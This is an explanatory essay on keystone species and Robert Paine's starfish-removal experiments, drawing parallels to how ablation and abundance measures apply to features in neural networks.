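# Keystone species and causal importance out of proportion to abundance, in ecosystems and neural networks

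## What it means for an effect to be out of proportion to abundance

A keystone species has a large effect on its ecological community, and one that is disproportionately large for its abundance. The ecologist Robert Paine introduced the term in 1969, a few years after an experiment in which he pried the starfish off a stretch of rocky shore and watched mussels take it over. The name refers to the wedge-shaped stone at the top of an arch, a small part of the masonry that keeps the rest from falling. The most direct way to look for a keystone species is to remove a species from a community and see what changes.

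Similarly, researchers who study artificial neural networks can easily record how strongly or how often each of a network's many internal parts is active. To test whether a part matters to the network's output, they switch it off. In both fields, the amount of something present is easier to measure than the effect of removing it, and sometimes predicts that effect poorly.

Paine had in mind a predator that prefers to eat a strong competitor and so stops it from crowding out other species. Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin (2025), in *Keystone Predation*, distinguish that process from the broader idea of a keystone species, which took shape as ecologists applied the word to pollinators, pathogens and plants. In December 1994, a small conference met in Hilo, Hawaii, to agree on what the word meant. The definition in use today comes from *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues,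 1996), which requires an impact that is "large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance". This definition leaves the mechanism open, so a beaver that floods a forest can qualify as well as a starfish that eats mussels.

Agreement on the wording of the definition did little to limit the term's use. Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’* (2024) reports that Ishana Shukla and her co-authors found 230 species considered keystones in 157 studies. The ecologist Bruce Menge told the magazine that nobody holds researchers who use the term to a common standard.

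### Keystone, dominant and foundation species

A dominant species also has a large effect, but that effect is in proportion to its large share of the community's biomass, the total mass of living matter. For example, removing the grass from a prairie would remove most of the plant growth and shelter, as expected when grass makes up most of the prairie.

Losing a dominant species may change a community as much as losing a keystone species. The total effect of a species is the change in some chosen measure when it disappears, and its per-unit effect is the total effect divided by its abundance beforehand. Both kinds of species have a large total effect, but the per-unit effect is ordinary for a dominant species and large for a keystone.

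Effect per unit of abundance can be measured per individual or per unit of biomass. The ecologist Anne Salomon compared individuals when she explained to Quanta Magazine that salmon are important but not keystones, because removing one salmon from a river does little, while removing one sea star from a patch of shore does a lot. Power and colleagues divide by biomass instead, which can give the opposite answer. An elephant will nearly always have a larger effect than a bacterium, but that may well not be true of a kilogram of each.

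A foundation species is one whose body provides habitat for many others. Trees are the obvious example. Ellison, Bank and colleagues, in *Loss of foundation species*, describe how eastern hemlocks in North America keep the air beneath them cool and damp and the streams among them steady. Salamanders, fish and invertebrates depend on those conditions. Blue mussels play a similar role in the Wadden Sea, where their beds slow the waves, stabilise the ground and give other species something to attach to, according to *Foundation species enhance food web complexity through non-trophic facilitation*.

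Ecologists disagree on whether a foundation species has a disproportionate effect. Paul Dayton, who coined the term in 1972, thought that it does, and Ellison (2019) agrees in *Foundation Species, Non-trophic Interactions, and the Value of Being Common*. Gillis and colleagues call the effect proportionate and treat foundation species as largely the same as dominant species. The index below supports their view, at least when abundance is measured as biomass.

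### The community importance index

To put a number on disproportion, Power and colleagues defined the community importance (CI) of a species as the proportional change in a community trait per unit change in the abundance of that species:

CI = (d(trait)/dp) × (1/trait)

The trait is the response variable the experimenter has chosen, such as the number of species, the yearly growth of plants or the abundance of some group of animals. The symbol p is the proportional abundance of the species in question, usually its biomass divided by the combined biomass of all the other species. Dividing the change in the trait by the trait itself gives a proportional change, which puts effects measured in kilograms and in species counts on the same scale.

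The full derivative includes the responses of all other species as p changes, including the prey, the prey's competitors, and whatever lives among them. A partial derivative would hold those species fixed and measure only direct effects, such as a predator eating its prey. An experiment to estimate the full derivative therefore has to run long enough for the indirect effects to appear.

In the field it is hard to change a population by a few per cent and detect the consequences. Ecologists more often remove the species altogether, and the formula becomes

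CI = ((tN − tD) / tN) × (1/p)

where tN is the trait in the intact community, tD is the trait after the species has gone, and p is the proportional abundance of the species before its removal. The first factor, taken without its sign, is the total effect. Multiplying by 1/p converts it to a per-unit effect.

The two versions agree if the trait changes along a straight line as p falls to zero. Otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose that half the present number of predators would be enough to keep the herbivores down. A small cut in the predator population then changes almost nothing and the derivative is close to zero, while complete removal transforms the place. (In neural networks the same gap can open between attribution, a gradient-based estimate of an intervention's effect, and the intervention itself.)

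A CI of 1 means the effect is exactly proportional to abundance. If a species has a p of 0.1 and the trait falls by 10 per cent when the species is removed, CI is 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the trait rises by 10 per cent, CI is −1. Negative values are common for predators when the trait is the abundance of their prey. A keystone species can have a positive or negative CI, but the absolute value must be far above 1.

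Proportionality is a convention that suits some traits better than others. A plant with a tenth of the biomass might reasonably account for a tenth of the plant growth, but there is no comparable reason to expect it to support a tenth of the species. *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* acknowledges that it is not completely obvious what a proportionate impact would be.

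The formula also favours rare species. A trait such as plant growth can fall by 100 per cent at most, so a positive CI cannot exceed 1/p. That ceiling is 1,000 for a species with a p of 0.001, 2 for one with a p of 0.5, and below 1 for a species that outweighs all the others combined. A foundation species that makes up most of the biomass therefore cannot have a disproportionate effect on any trait that falls when it dies, however much the community depends on it. High CI scores for rare species also result partly from dividing by a small p. Valls and colleagues (2015), in *Keystone species*, examined this sort of problem by testing, over 101 modelled food webs, how much impact and biomass each contributed to the scores that different indices produce.

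### A worked example, and the need for two tests

An invented meadow holds 1,200 kg of living matter, and its plants grow by 1,000 kg a year. That yearly growth is the trait. One grass weighs 400 kg and everything else weighs 800 kg, so the grass has a p of 0.5. Weasels, which eat the voles that eat the plants, weigh 12 kg in total, for a p of about 0.01. The entire population of a scarce beetle weighs 12 grams, for a p of about 0.00001. An ecologist removes each of the three in turn from an otherwise intact meadow.

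| Species removed | p | Plant growth afterwards | Total effect | CI | Change in CI if growth is 10 kg out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.5 | 500 kg | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weasel | 0.01 | 600 kg | 0.4 | 40 | 1 |
| Beetle | 0.00001 | 999.5 kg | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |

The grass is a dominant species because its effect is large and in proportion to its biomass. The weasel is a keystone species because it has nearly the same total effect with 3 per cent of the grass's biomass. The beetle has the highest CI of the three, but its effect is negligible. Its CI is also close to meaningless as a measurement. As the last column shows, a 1 per cent error in plant growth, which would be excellent precision for fieldwork, changes the beetle's CI by twenty times its value.

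For this reason, Power and colleagues set two conditions for a keystone species. The absolute value of its CI must be much greater than 1, and its total effect must be large enough to detect in a noisy natural system and to alter that system profoundly. For example, a cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze might have a far larger effect than expected from its tiny biomass, but it would not qualify because the sneezing would not change the savannah much. A distemper virus that killed lions could qualify.

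The 1996 paper considered it premature to set a number for how large a keystone's total effect must be, or for how far that effect must exceed what its abundance would predict. In 2012, *The keystone species concept*, by Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, pointed out that there was still no threshold. It also objected that the vast majority of species weigh very little compared with their whole community, so a definition based on disproportion would admit most species and almost every top predator. This is a valid objection to using the CI ratio alone, as the beetle shows. Requiring a large total effect answers it, but that requirement is of limited use without a number. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker would rather drop proportion altogether and call a keystone any species "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function". That definition is easier to apply, but it would count both the grass and the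 weasel as keystones, and the term is meant to distinguish between them.

Many accounts of keystone species rely on a diagram from the 1996 paper that plots total effect against proportional biomass. A diagonal line marks effects proportional to biomass. Starfish, sea otters, a predatory whelk and freshwater bass sit high above the line at the left, while trees, giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals sit near it at the upper right. The diagram explains the concept well, but according to its caption, the positions of the species "represent educated guesses".

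### What could count as abundance in a neural network

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Its prediction loss is low when it gives a high probability to the actual next token. Loss is a common response variable in experiments on these models, much as species count is in ecology.

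Among the model's working parts are neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes it through a fixed function, and the resulting number is its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal state on a token as a sum of learned directions:

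x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of numbers that makes up the state at one place in the model, b is a constant, and each d is a direction from a fixed dictionary, which may hold many thousands. Each f, usually zero or positive, measures how much of its direction is present. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero on any given token, hence "sparse". Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature (or, in many papers, a latent). A feature's activation strength is the value of its f on a given input, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens on which f is not zero.

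Ablation is the neural-network counterpart of removing a species. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average over many texts, then runs the rest of the model and records how the output changes. The choice of value can affect the result. If a neuron's activation stays around 5 whatever the text, setting it to zero puts the rest of the model in a condition that never occurred in training and may do severe damage, whereas setting it to 5 removes only the small variations and may do nothing. For a feature that is inactive on almost every token, the average is close to zero, so the two methods are nearly the same.

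A neural network has equivalents of removal and total effect, but no obvious equivalent of p, the proportional abundance. At least three quantities could serve as p.

On a single input, activation strength is the most natural candidate for a feature's abundance. Averaged over all tokens, including those where the feature is inactive, it resembles biomass, since it equals how often the feature appears times its average strength when it does. Unlike biomass, it has no fixed scale. Doubling the length of a direction d and halving every value of its f leaves the sum unchanged, so activations of 10 on two features are comparable only if the dictionary gives all directions the same length, as many do.

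Firing frequency avoids the problem of scale, since doubling an activation does not make it occur more often. Dividing the total effect over a body of text by the frequency gives an effect per firing, similar to Salomon's effect per sea star. But frequency counts weak and very strong activations equally.

The crudest measure of abundance is the number of units. A single feature always counts as one unit, so ranking features by effect per unit is the same as ranking them by total effect. The measure becomes useful when researchers remove parts in groups and want to know whether 1 per cent of the neurons accounts for more than 1 per cent of the effect. The ecological parallel is what Power and colleagues provisionally call "keystone guilds", groups of similar species whose joint impact is large for their joint biomass.

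The choice of abundance measure can change which of two features has the larger effect relative to its abundance. Suppose feature A fires on half of all tokens with a strength of 2, and ablating it raises the average loss by 0.05. Feature B fires on one token in a thousand with a strength of 40, and ablating it raises the average loss by 0.001. Per firing, B has ten times the effect of A (1 against 0.1). Per unit of average activation, A has twice the effect of B (0.05 against 0.025). Per feature, A has fifty times the effect of B. The size of B's effect also depends on which tokens are averaged. An increase of 0.001 looks negligible over all text, but if the damage falls only on the tokens where B fires, the loss on those tokens rises by 1, which is a large increase.

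## The starfish removed from a rocky shore

The choice of what to count matters just as much on the shore where the keystone idea began. In the spring of 1963 Robert Paine, newly hired at the University of Washington, led a class to Mukkaw Bay, near the north-western corner of the state. There he pointed out a band of ochre stars, *Pisaster ochraceus*, just below the mussel beds. These starfish eat mussels, barnacles and other shellfish. According to *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016), Paine took the band as a sign that the starfish were stopping the mussels from monopolising the rock, and so leaving room for other species. He set out to test the idea by removing the starfish.

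Rocky shores suit this kind of test because most of the animals there run short of space before any other resource, and an observer can see at low tide which species occupies the rock. Changes also appear within months.

### The plot at Mukkaw Bay

From June 1963, Paine kept ochre stars off a stretch of shore about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom, and left the stretch beside it alone as a control. He pried the animals off with a crowbar and threw them into the sea, according to *Robert T. Paine*, a memoir by ecologists who knew him (Power, Estes and colleagues, 2018). At irregular intervals he ran lines across both stretches and recorded the larger invertebrates and the seaweeds along them. The results take up about a page of *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966).

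The control stretch looked the same throughout. A band of California mussels, large acorn barnacles and goose-necked barnacles ran along the middle of the shore. The community below it was more mixed. Paine listed 15 species there: young of the three species in the band, a smaller acorn barnacle in scattered clumps, one kind of anemone, two chitons and two limpets that browse on algae, four seaweeds, a sponge, and a sea slug that eats the sponge.

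The small acorn barnacle spread first on the cleared stretch and held 60 to 80 per cent of the space by September. By the following June, fast-growing young mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding it out, and Paine expected the mussels to end up with most of the rock. All the seaweeds except one that grows on other organisms had disappeared or were disappearing because they had nowhere to attach. The chitons and larger limpets left, short of space and food, and the number of species fell from 15 to eight.

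Ochre stars do not eat the sponge, the sea slug or the anemones, but after the starfish were removed, the sponge and the slug disappeared and the anemones became fewer. The starfish had helped these species indirectly by eating the animals that would otherwise have covered the rock.

Paine had also recorded what the starfish ate, in 1,049 observations over a year. Barnacles were a major part of the diet by number, but by calories they were only about a third as important as the California mussel, and a browsing chiton was about as important as the mussel. Neither ranking would have identified the mussel as the prey that mattered most to the other species on the shore. Unlike mussels, chitons do not take over the rock when the starfish are removed. Power and colleagues point out that diet records can also mislead because a predator may have already eaten most of a prey species, leaving it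 scarce in the records.

Removing the starfish lowered the number of species in the plot but raised its standing crop, the total mass of living things on it. Paine expected the standing crop to keep rising until the mussels were fully grown. So even in the original experiment, the direction of the effect depended on whether one measured species number or biomass.

One cleared plot and one control are weak evidence, because any local accident that favoured mussels on one of the two stretches could have produced a difference between them. Paine also published before the cleared plot had reached an equilibrium, as he acknowledged in the paper. Half a century later he told Lafferty and Suchanek that the paper was "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". Still, the hypothesis could explain the order of the changes, in which each arrival pushed out a weaker competitor for space,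 and the neighbouring control did not change in the same way.

### Snails that multiplied without replacing the starfish

The number of species fell even though another predator became more common in the plot cleared of starfish. The density of whelks, small predatory snails that Paine knew as *Thais*, rose 10- to 20-fold there. Whelks also eat barnacles, and Paine had no doubt that they slowed the mussels' advance. They may have partly compensated for the loss of the starfish. In compensation, other members of a system take over the role of the one removed, which shrinks the measured effect of the removal.

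He attributed the failure to how the two animals feed. A whelk drills into one barnacle at a time and leaves the empty shell stuck to the rock. An ochre star can remove 20 to 60 barnacles at once, which opens a patch where something else can settle. The whelks ate some of the same food as the starfish but cleared little of the bare space the other species depended on. He saw the same thing in Costa Rica, where whelks clustered at 75 to 125 per square metre on rocks with few other species.

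A survey that counted all predators in the plot together could easily have recorded more of them after the starfish were removed than before. That count would have been a poor guide to how much predation benefited the rest of the community.

### Mexico, Costa Rica and the word "keystone"

Most of the 1966 paper compares feeding relationships at Mukkaw Bay with those on two warmer shores, rather than describing the removal. Paine counted the species in the food web beneath the top predator on each shore. The web had 11 species at Mukkaw Bay and 45 in the northern Gulf of California, where the top predator was another starfish, *Heliaster*. On the Pacific coast of Costa Rica, the top predators were two kinds of whelk instead of a starfish. The web there had eight species, and a small mussel and barnacles shared the rocks with little else.

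The comparison gives only modest support to the idea that a predator able to clear space keeps a shore diverse. The two shores with starfish differed from each other by 34 species, while Mukkaw Bay differed by only three from Costa Rica, which had no starfish. The Costa Rican figures came from five days of observation. The three shores are also far apart and differ in many ways besides their predators. Paine considered some of these differences. Stable temperatures, for example, could not explain the pattern, because the richest shore had the widest annual range (about 15 to 31 °C) and Costa Rica one of the narrowest (26 to 32 °C). But he had no figures for the productivity of the two southern shores. Lafferty and Suchanek report that later authors almost never cite the comparison and instead cite the page about removing starfish with a crowbar.

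By Lafferty and Suchanek's count, about 22 per cent of those who cite the 1966 paper also cite it for the keystone concept, though the word does not appear there. Paine introduced the word in a short note in 1969. He wrote that a single native species high in the food web could greatly alter which species were present and what the place looked like, and he called such populations "the keystone of the community's structure". *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation* (Mills, Soule and Doak, 1993) reproduces the passage.

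Paine did raise the idea of disproportion in 1966, but about predatory snails in Mexico rather than the ochre star. The snails sat between the starfish there and the smaller carnivores in the food web. Paine reasoned that if predation high in the web helps to maintain diversity, these snails would have "an effect on the community composition out of proportion to their abundance".

Lafferty and Suchanek describe the ochre star as abundant in its band below the mussels, and it was conspicuous enough for Paine to show to a class. It can still be a keystone species, because that requires a low share of the community's biomass relative to its effect, not rarity. Animals can be common on a shore and still weigh little in total compared with the mussels and barnacles covering the rock.

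The 1966 paper gives no weights for the starfish or for the community around it, so nobody can calculate the starfish's community importance index from those data. The species count does allow a rough bound. Losing seven of 15 species is a total effect of 0.47, which would be proportionate only if the starfish weighed nearly half as much as everything else combined. The result would also depend on where the community's boundary is drawn, because starfish make up a larger share of the strip where they gather than of the whole shore with its mussel beds.

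### Longer removals, and mussels too big to eat

Paine's later work addressed some weaknesses of the first experiment. *Intertidal Community Structure* (Paine, 1974) reported starfish removals at two places and measured how far the lower edge of the mussel bed moved. At Mukkaw Bay, the mussels advanced 0.85 metres down the shore in five years, while two adjacent control sites showed no movement. On Tatoosh Island, a rocky outcrop off the same coast, they advanced by as much as 1.93 metres in three years, on rock sloping at 40 degrees. The edge there also did not move wherever the starfish remained. Photographs taken up to nine years apart showed that the edge was normally steady.

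The edge of the mussel bed was a better measure of the starfish's effect than a species count from a single plot. It had been stable beforehand, so any change was easy to see, and it moved in the direction the hypothesis predicted. By then the mussels at Mukkaw Bay had excluded more than 25 species of invertebrates and seaweeds from the rock surface. Paine estimated from the survival of goose-necked barnacles that one competitor might take 76 months to eliminate another, so a much shorter experiment could miss some of the losses.

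Power, Estes and colleagues add what happened when the removals stopped after five years. The mussel bed stayed. Mussels that had grown up without starfish had become too large for the starfish to eat, so the predator's return did not undo the effect of its absence. This complicates the reading of a removal as a measure of what a species is doing at present. At Mukkaw Bay the starfish were keeping mussels out of the lower shore by eating them small, and could no longer do so once the mussels had had a few years' start. (A researcher who ablates part of a neural network faces no such aftermath. The network's weights are unchanged, and it behaves as before the next time it runs intact.)

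### Eight species or three hundred

At the end of his account of the plot, Paine mentioned that he had no data on the smallest animals. As the lower shore changed from a patchy mat of algae to a mass of the threads that anchor mussels, the creatures living there must have changed too. In 1974 he said more explicitly that his counts covered "primary space", the surface of the rock itself, and left out whatever lived on or among other organisms, such as the animals on a mussel's shell.

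Most of the species on the shore turned out to live in the mussel beds. The California mussel is a foundation species. Its shells add hard surface for more animals to attach to, the gaps between them give shelter, and silt builds up underneath. At Paine's suggestion, Thomas Suchanek sampled mussel beds at three sites on Tatoosh Island and one at nearby Shi Shi between 1974 and 1976. He identified 304 species, including worms, mites, sea cucumbers, small crustaceans and a few fish. Between 58 and 74 per cent of the associated species moved about within the bed, and the rest lived attached to hard surfaces or buried in the silt.

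Lafferty and Suchanek compare these figures with the counts from bare rock. At Tatoosh Island, where starfish keep the mussels away, about 15 to 18 species occupy the rock surface, or about 45 including species attached to other organisms. Where starfish are nearly absent and mussels have taken over, about eight species occupy the rock and more than 300 others live in the mussel bed.

The proportional change in the number of species on the rock at Mukkaw Bay, (tN − tD)/tN, is (15 − 8)/15, or +0.47. For the whole community, using the Tatoosh figures, it is (45 − 300)/45, or about −5.7.

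| What the count includes | With starfish | Without starfish | (tN − tD)/tN | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species on the rock surface (Mukkaw Bay) | 15 | 8 | +0.47 | falls by 47 per cent |
| Whole community (Tatoosh Island, some samples from Shi Shi) | about 45 | over 300 | about −5.7 | rises by about 570 per cent |

The two figures have opposite signs. Converting them to community importance scores would not change this, because it means dividing each by the starfish's share of the biomass, which is positive. Their sizes are harder to compare, because a count can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise without limit. In terms of ratios, one count nearly halves and the other becomes almost seven times as large.

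The direction of the second change is more reliable than its size. The rows of the table come from different places. Suchanek's 304 species came from mussel beds in general, and the three ochre stars in his samples confirm that he was not working in plots cleared of starfish. It is also unclear whether anyone searched for the 45 species as thoroughly as for the 304. Suchanek took 54 samples totalling 5.4 square metres and identified over 389,000 individuals. More than 30 of the species turned up only once, so a smaller effort would have produced a shorter list.

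The starfish's effect on diversity also depends on the area studied. Mussel beds exist higher up the shore whether or not starfish are present lower down, and 39 of the 54 samples came from the high and middle levels. Many of the 300 species were therefore already living a few metres from the bare rock. Removing the starfish lets them spread downward, which greatly raises the number of species in the strip that the mussels invade. It would add far fewer species to the shore as a whole, where some seaweeds that need open rock could become scarce. Either scale is valid, but a claim that the starfish raises or lowers diversity is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

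The ochre star is still a keystone species, because its effect is large by either count and the definition does not require the effect to be beneficial. But the second count undermines the lesson that most readers took from the experiment, that predators increase diversity. According to Lafferty and Suchanek, about 30 per cent of the papers citing Paine do so for a general statement of that kind. Only 1 per cent specify that he counted species occupying primary space, and 0.5 per cent mention that mussels provide habitat for other species. They conclude that the result will apply to another ecosystem only if the strongest competitor there is not a foundation species, or if the count leaves out the species that live on it.

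### Exposed and sheltered shores in Oregon

Paine worked on shores open to the full force of the Pacific. Bruce Menge, a former student of his, asked whether the starfish was equally important elsewhere. *The Keystone Species Concept: Variation in Interaction Strength in a Rocky Intertidal Habitat* (Menge, Berlow and colleagues, 1994) reports experiments run in 1990 and 1991 at two places on the central Oregon coast, Boiler Bay and Strawberry Hill. Each place had one study area exposed to waves and one sheltered from them.

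To measure how heavily the starfish preyed on mussels, the researchers moved clumps of 50 mussels into plots on the lower shore, some with starfish and some without, and recorded how long the mussels survived. To test whether this predation affected the community, they marked patches in the same plots and recorded which animals recolonised them. They also tracked, every month for four years, how many young mussels arrived at each site and how fast mussels grew.

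The transplanted mussels all died within two weeks on the exposed shore at Strawberry Hill, but took more than a year to die on the sheltered shore at Boiler Bay. The effect on the community varied even more. The absence of starfish detectably changed what grew back during the main experiment only on the exposed shore at Strawberry Hill. Young mussels arrived and grew unusually fast there, and a smaller species, *Mytilus trossulus*, dominated the space within nine months.

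Whelks, which had become larger and more numerous without starfish, halted the mussels' increase after 14 months. At Mukkaw Bay, a 10- to 20-fold rise in whelks had not prevented the loss of species. The difference probably has to do with which mussel was spreading. Menge, Cerny-Chipman and colleagues (2016) note in *Sea Star Wasting Disease in the Keystone Predator Pisaster ochraceus in Oregon* that one local whelk cannot eat California mussels of four to six centimetres and that another does not eat that species in Oregon at all. Whelks may be able to control a small mussel species without being able to replace starfish in controlling a large one. The 1994 paper reports that, in the longer run, starfish did keep large California mussels off the lower shore in Oregon, as in Washington, but only at wave-exposed sites.

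The Oregon team distinguished three kinds of shore. On exposed headlands the starfish was a keystone predator. In a sheltered cove, starfish, whelks and perhaps other predators shared a weaker effect, which the team called diffuse predation. At the sheltered part of Strawberry Hill, sand occasionally buried the rock and killed the mussels, so predators of any kind made little difference. Power and colleagues note that places where the starfish did and did not act as a keystone were sometimes only tens of metres apart.

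The supply of young mussels seems to explain much of this. A predator that eats mussels prevents a takeover where many arrive and grow quickly, but removing it changes little where few arrive, even though its habits are the same. Menge and his co-authors surveyed 17 examples from marine and other habitats for features that might distinguish communities with a keystone predator from those with diffuse predation. None of the 11 differences that ecologists had proposed did so, and the rate at which prey are produced was the most promising candidate. Even a preference for eating the dominant competitor, which had seemed to define the ochre star's role, occurred in both kinds of community.

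By the 1994 count, Paine's result repeats at four exposed headlands in Oregon and Washington. But the ochre star plays a keystone role only on certain stretches of coast, so whether it is a keystone species depends on the location as well as the species.

### An epidemic that removed starfish from a whole coast

In June 2013, starfish along the Pacific coast of North America began dying in enormous numbers from sea star wasting disease. They twisted their arms, developed lesions, lost their grip on the rock and fell apart. The disease affected more than 20 species between Alaska and Mexico, including the ochre star. For ecologists, it in effect repeated Paine's experiment on a scale that no research team could or would have attempted.

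The disease reached Oregon in April 2014. Menge and colleagues (2016) found that by September the density of ochre stars had fallen by 59 to 84 per cent and their biomass by 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the site. The team had been measuring predation there for years by transplanting mussels into plots that were either fully fenced or partly open to starfish. After the die-off, starfish ate mussels at a far lower rate than in the previous two decades, so the disease had removed much of the predation as well as the animals.

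The die-off was a much less controlled experiment than removing starfish with a crowbar. Some starfish survived everywhere, and other starfish species died alongside the ochre star. No comparable stretch of coast escaped the die-off, so there was no control. The biggest problem for interpretation was that the longest marine heatwave on record struck the same waters between late 2013 and 2016. Any change in the community after 2013 could be due to the missing predators, the heat, or both.

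*Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad-scale decline and hinder recovery* (Gerraty, Cox-Ammann and colleagues, 2026) uses more than two decades of monitoring at 17 sites along 1,200 kilometres of coast, from central Oregon to central California. Ochre star biomass averaged 60 per cent of the highest value recorded at each site before the outbreak, then fell to 26 per cent. At the 13 sites with suitable surveys from before and after, the share of the shore covered by California mussels rose by 7.5 percentage points.

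The position of the new mussels is better evidence of the cause than their quantity. Heat and drying set the upper limit of a mussel bed, while starfish set the lower one. If the loss of starfish was responsible, the bed should have spread downward while its upper edge stayed in place. Gerraty and colleagues found that the level below which the lowest tenth of the mussels lived dropped by 13 centimetres and the median level dropped by 11, while the level above which the highest tenth lived did not change detectably. The heatwave alone does not obviously explain why mussels would spread only at the bottom edge.

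Thirteen centimetres is much less than the 85 that Paine recorded at Mukkaw Bay in five years. Some of the difference is to be expected, because Paine removed the starfish as completely as he could from shores where they mattered a great deal, whereas the epidemic left many alive. The later figure also averages over many kinds of site, and the two studies defined the edge of the bed differently.

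On the Monterey Peninsula in California, the response was stronger. Smith, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Keystone interdependence*, compared four sites before and after 2013 and found that average mussel cover had risen from 5.4 to 18.4 per cent. Mean mussel length had also increased from 38 to 48 millimetres, and the mussels had spread toward the low-tide line. The increase came about three years after the loss of the starfish, because young mussels first had to arrive and grow. Researchers surveying the sites in 2014 might therefore have concluded that the ochre star mattered little there.

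Sea otters then ate more of the mussels that had spread after the starfish declined. The share of their foraging effort spent on mussels rose from about 7 per cent before the outbreak to about 18 per cent afterwards, although mussel cover remained far above its old level. The otters were also eating more sea urchins, which had become easier to find at about the same time, so the growth of the local otter population cannot be credited to mussels alone.

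### What lost ground, and how much of it was the heat

The species that most clearly suffered was the sea palm, *Postelsia palmaeformis*, a kelp shaped like a small palm tree that grows among the mussels on wave-beaten rock. It dies back every year and needs gaps in the mussel bed, made by storms or starfish, to grow again. After 2014 its density fell at 13 of the 16 sites that Gerraty and colleagues could compare, by about half on average, and it vanished from the two southernmost.

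The heat probably started the decline. Sea palms dwindled within a year or two of the warming, faster than mussels could have crowded them out, and losses were heaviest in the south, where the species was already near the warm end of its range. Gerraty and colleagues cite laboratory work showing that sea palms cannot withstand long periods above 15 °C. The loss of starfish seems to have mattered more afterwards, as mussels spread over the rock. In repeated photographs from five sites, sea palm cover fell from 81 per cent of its maximum to 9 per cent, while mussel cover rose from 28 per cent of its maximum to 88 per cent. The mussels left sea palms little room to return when the water cooled.

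This account is plausible and fits what Paine's removals showed mussels can do. But it is still a reconstruction, because the heatwave and the disease struck the same coast at nearly the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Only one of the frequently surveyed sites went through the heatwave without a significant loss of ochre stars, and one site is too few for a comparison. The monitoring teams also counted starfish, mussels and sea palms in different plots, though these were never more than 200 metres apart.

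Results varied from place to place, as the Oregon experiments suggested they would. Every site south of Salmon Creek, in Sonoma County, lost more than 70 per cent of its sea palms. Further north, changes ranged from losses of over 90 per cent at two sites to a gain of 75 per cent at another, although the sites with gains were surveyed only a few times. Sea palm populations in British Columbia were stable over the same years. Gerraty and colleagues suggest that heavier waves and drifting logs tear enough gaps in northern mussel beds that sea palms there depend less on starfish.

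When the starfish began dying off, marine biologists told the press that their loss would harm the shore's diversity. Lafferty and Suchanek replied that a sceptic could call the disease a benefit, because more mussels would survive to shelter the hundreds of species associated with them. Mussels have since spread and at least one species that needs open rock has declined, which supports the mechanism behind both views. But neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study reports how the total number of species changed, so these studies do not supply the whole-community count that was missing from Paine's experiment.

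### The cause of the disease and the state of recovery

For years, a virus was the leading suspected cause of the epidemic. Menge and colleagues (2016) considered a densovirus the likely immediate cause, but stressed that the epidemic's trigger remained unclear. In 2025, a team led by Melanie Prentice instead identified a bacterium, *Vibrio pectenicida* strain FHCF-3. The species was already known for killing scallop larvae in French hatcheries. Zhong, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Draft genome sequence of Vibrio pectenicida strain FHCF-3* that the strain has the genetic potential to make a type of toxin that punches holes in cell membranes.

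The bacterium was identified as a cause of wasting in the sunflower star, a large many-armed species that lives mostly below the tide line, so Blackwood, King and colleagues (2026), in *Microbe Profile*, call the strain "a causative agent" of wasting in that species. They say it is still unknown how the bacterium spreads, how it infects a starfish and what role the environment plays. Several studies, including one on ochre stars in Washington, link outbreaks to warm water, but Menge and colleagues found that wasting in Oregon increased when the water was cool. The role of temperature affects how well the epidemic can serve as a removal experiment. If heat made the disease worse, the places that lost the most starfish would also tend to be those where heat did the most direct harm to other species.

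Ochre stars have partly recovered. In Oregon, 7 to 300 times as many young ones appeared between autumn 2014 and spring 2015 as in the year before, depending on the site. Across the coast that Gerraty and colleagues studied, biomass from 2017 to 2024 averaged 45 per cent of the site maximum, or about three-quarters of its level before the outbreak. At a few sites, including the two southernmost, it was still well below its pre-outbreak level.

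Starfish can return to a shore without immediately regaining their former effect on it. Small starfish cannot eat large mussels, as Moritsch and Raimondi explain in *Reduction and recovery of keystone predation pressure after disease-related mass mortality* (2018), so a young population hunts less effectively than an adult population of the same size. Gerraty and colleagues also warn that during the years without predators, some mussels may have grown too large for any starfish to eat, as some had by the time Paine stopped his removals. On those shores, the ochre star could return to its old abundance well before it has as much influence as it once did.

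The sunflower star has fared much worse. It was still critically endangered in August 2026, when *Billions of sea stars have died* (Ryan, 2026) reported on an effort by University of Washington researchers and the Samish Indian Nation to bring it back.

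## Sea otters, urchins and kelp: a removal nobody designed

Sea otters, like sunflower stars, eat sea urchins. Hunters had removed otters from most of the same coast long before ecologists thought of removing species as an experiment. Fur traders began killing otters in the North Pacific in the 1740s. By 1911, when a treaty ended most of the hunting, only a few small colonies remained between Russia and Mexico. Some of these colonies grew and spread during the twentieth century, while other islands and stretches of shore remained without otters. Ecologists who came to study otters around 1970 could therefore compare places with and without them.

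A comparison like this is a natural experiment, in which something other than the researcher decides which places lose the species. It can cover whole islands, whereas Paine's experiment covered eight metres of shore. But nobody chose the islands at random or surveyed them before the hunting began.

### From otter to urchin to kelp

Sea otters have no blubber and eat up to about a quarter of their weight each day to keep warm. Urchins are easy prey because they move slowly and sit in plain view. *Ecology of Intertidal Benches of Amchitka Island, Alaska* (Palmisano, O'Clair and Nakatani, 1975) reports that otters caught urchins more readily than the bottom fish they prefer, which are quicker and better camouflaged. Young otters apparently could not catch anything else very consistently.

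Urchins in turn graze on kelp, the large brown seaweeds that form underwater forests on rocky seafloor. An urchin that chews through the base of a plant sets the rest adrift, so it can destroy far more than it eats. Where there are enough urchins, they leave a "barren" of bare or encrusted rock with scattered urchins and hardly any kelp.

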